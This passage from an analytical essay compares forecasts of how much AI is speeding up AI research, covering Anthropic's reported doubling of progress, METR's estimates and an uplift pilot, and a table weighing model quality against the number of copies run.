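The difference between the columns may explain a disagreement between Greenblatt and Anthropic. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a 4-fold productivity gain from a staff survey, and estimated that doubling overall progress would require a gain about ten times larger. Greenblatt objects in a Redwood Research essay that a 40-fold gain would do far more than double progress. That is right if the gain means faster employees. But if it means more employees, Davidson and Houlden's exponents imply that doubling progress would take almost exactly 40 times as many. Greenblatt also complains that Anthropic never made clear which it meant.

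None of this separates quality from headcount. METR's estimate is a single number, and a twofold acceleration could come from a few excellent copies or many mediocre ones. The estimate's uncertainty is also very large when converted to headcount. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, its range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to 2 to 190 times the headcount, even if AI caused all of the acceleration.

A doubling of Anthropic's overall progress would be poor evidence against a high exchange rate, even though it seems to fit a low one better. If Anthropic made two years of normal progress in one, its effective compute rose by about two OOMs. By the end of that year, research would have become 16 times as fast with a 4-fold gain in pace per OOM, or about 5 times as fast with a 2.2-fold gain, whereas doubling overall progress requires a software speedup of only about 3. But both rates describe a company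 whose AI does all of the research. While people still do some of it, they limit how much a better model can help. New ideas also get harder to find, which offsets part of the gain.

METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute for research might. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that counting the growth in research compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, if experiment compute rose in proportion to labour, doubling progress would require only 2.5 times as much of each, instead of 5.3 times the labour alone. Anyone who measured only the pace of progress couldn't tell whether it rose because of more experiment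 compute or because of better or more numerous researchers.

The assessment is some evidence against the most pessimistic views of labour. If more labour could never make software improve more than twice as fast, as with a ρ of −1 in Davidson's table of ceilings, AI labour alone couldn't have doubled overall progress. That view could still be right if growth in experiment compute contributed to the doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding and most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

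The result surprised some forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In 2025, the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecast for automated coding by three to five years, largely because it expected smaller speedups before full automation. Both now look too cautious about the early stages. They may have underestimated how good the models would be, how many copies Anthropic would run, or how much either would help, so their error doesn't show which exchange rate to change.

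In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

With a λ of 0.6, that is equivalent to 2.7 times as many researchers using the older model. If the whole company gained as much and α is 0.5, research would become 1.3 times as fast. That speedup would fit a 4-fold gain per OOM if Fable 5 had about 1.6 times the effective compute of Opus 4.6, or a 2.2-fold gain if it had about 2.4 times. The pilot covers only one task, and people did part of the work. But unlike the company-wide estimate, it holds the task and the human time fixed while changing the model.

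### The forecasts side by side

The table expresses each forecast's exchange rate as how many times as many copies it would take to match a tenfold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt's exchange rate and mix come from two separate estimates. The AI Futures Model's figures cover only taste, with an assumed ceiling of 20. The speedups measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the forecasts.

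| Forecast | Copies that match ten times the effective compute | Mix it favours | Projected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 100× | Frontier copies, unless a model ten times cheaper trails by less than 0.5 OOM | 8× for software at first, then about 4 years of AI progress in the first year |
| The same model with the survey-based rate | 14× | Nearly a tie between frontier copies and ten times as many cheaper ones | 8× for software at first, then about 2 years of AI progress in the first year |
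| Greenblatt | 25–40× | 3× the copies, 1.25× the speed and better quality for each OOM | About 5 years of progress in the first year |
| AI Futures Model | 28× with a human-sized coding staff, 170× with 1,000 times the labour | The best model for choosing experiments, many copies for coding | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding |
| METR's simpler model | No number is enough | Better models, since extra copies add nothing | Research output 300–3,000 times higher by 2035 |
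| Dean, for AI 2027 | Not stated, but high | 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second in late 2027 | 50× by the third quarter of 2027 |
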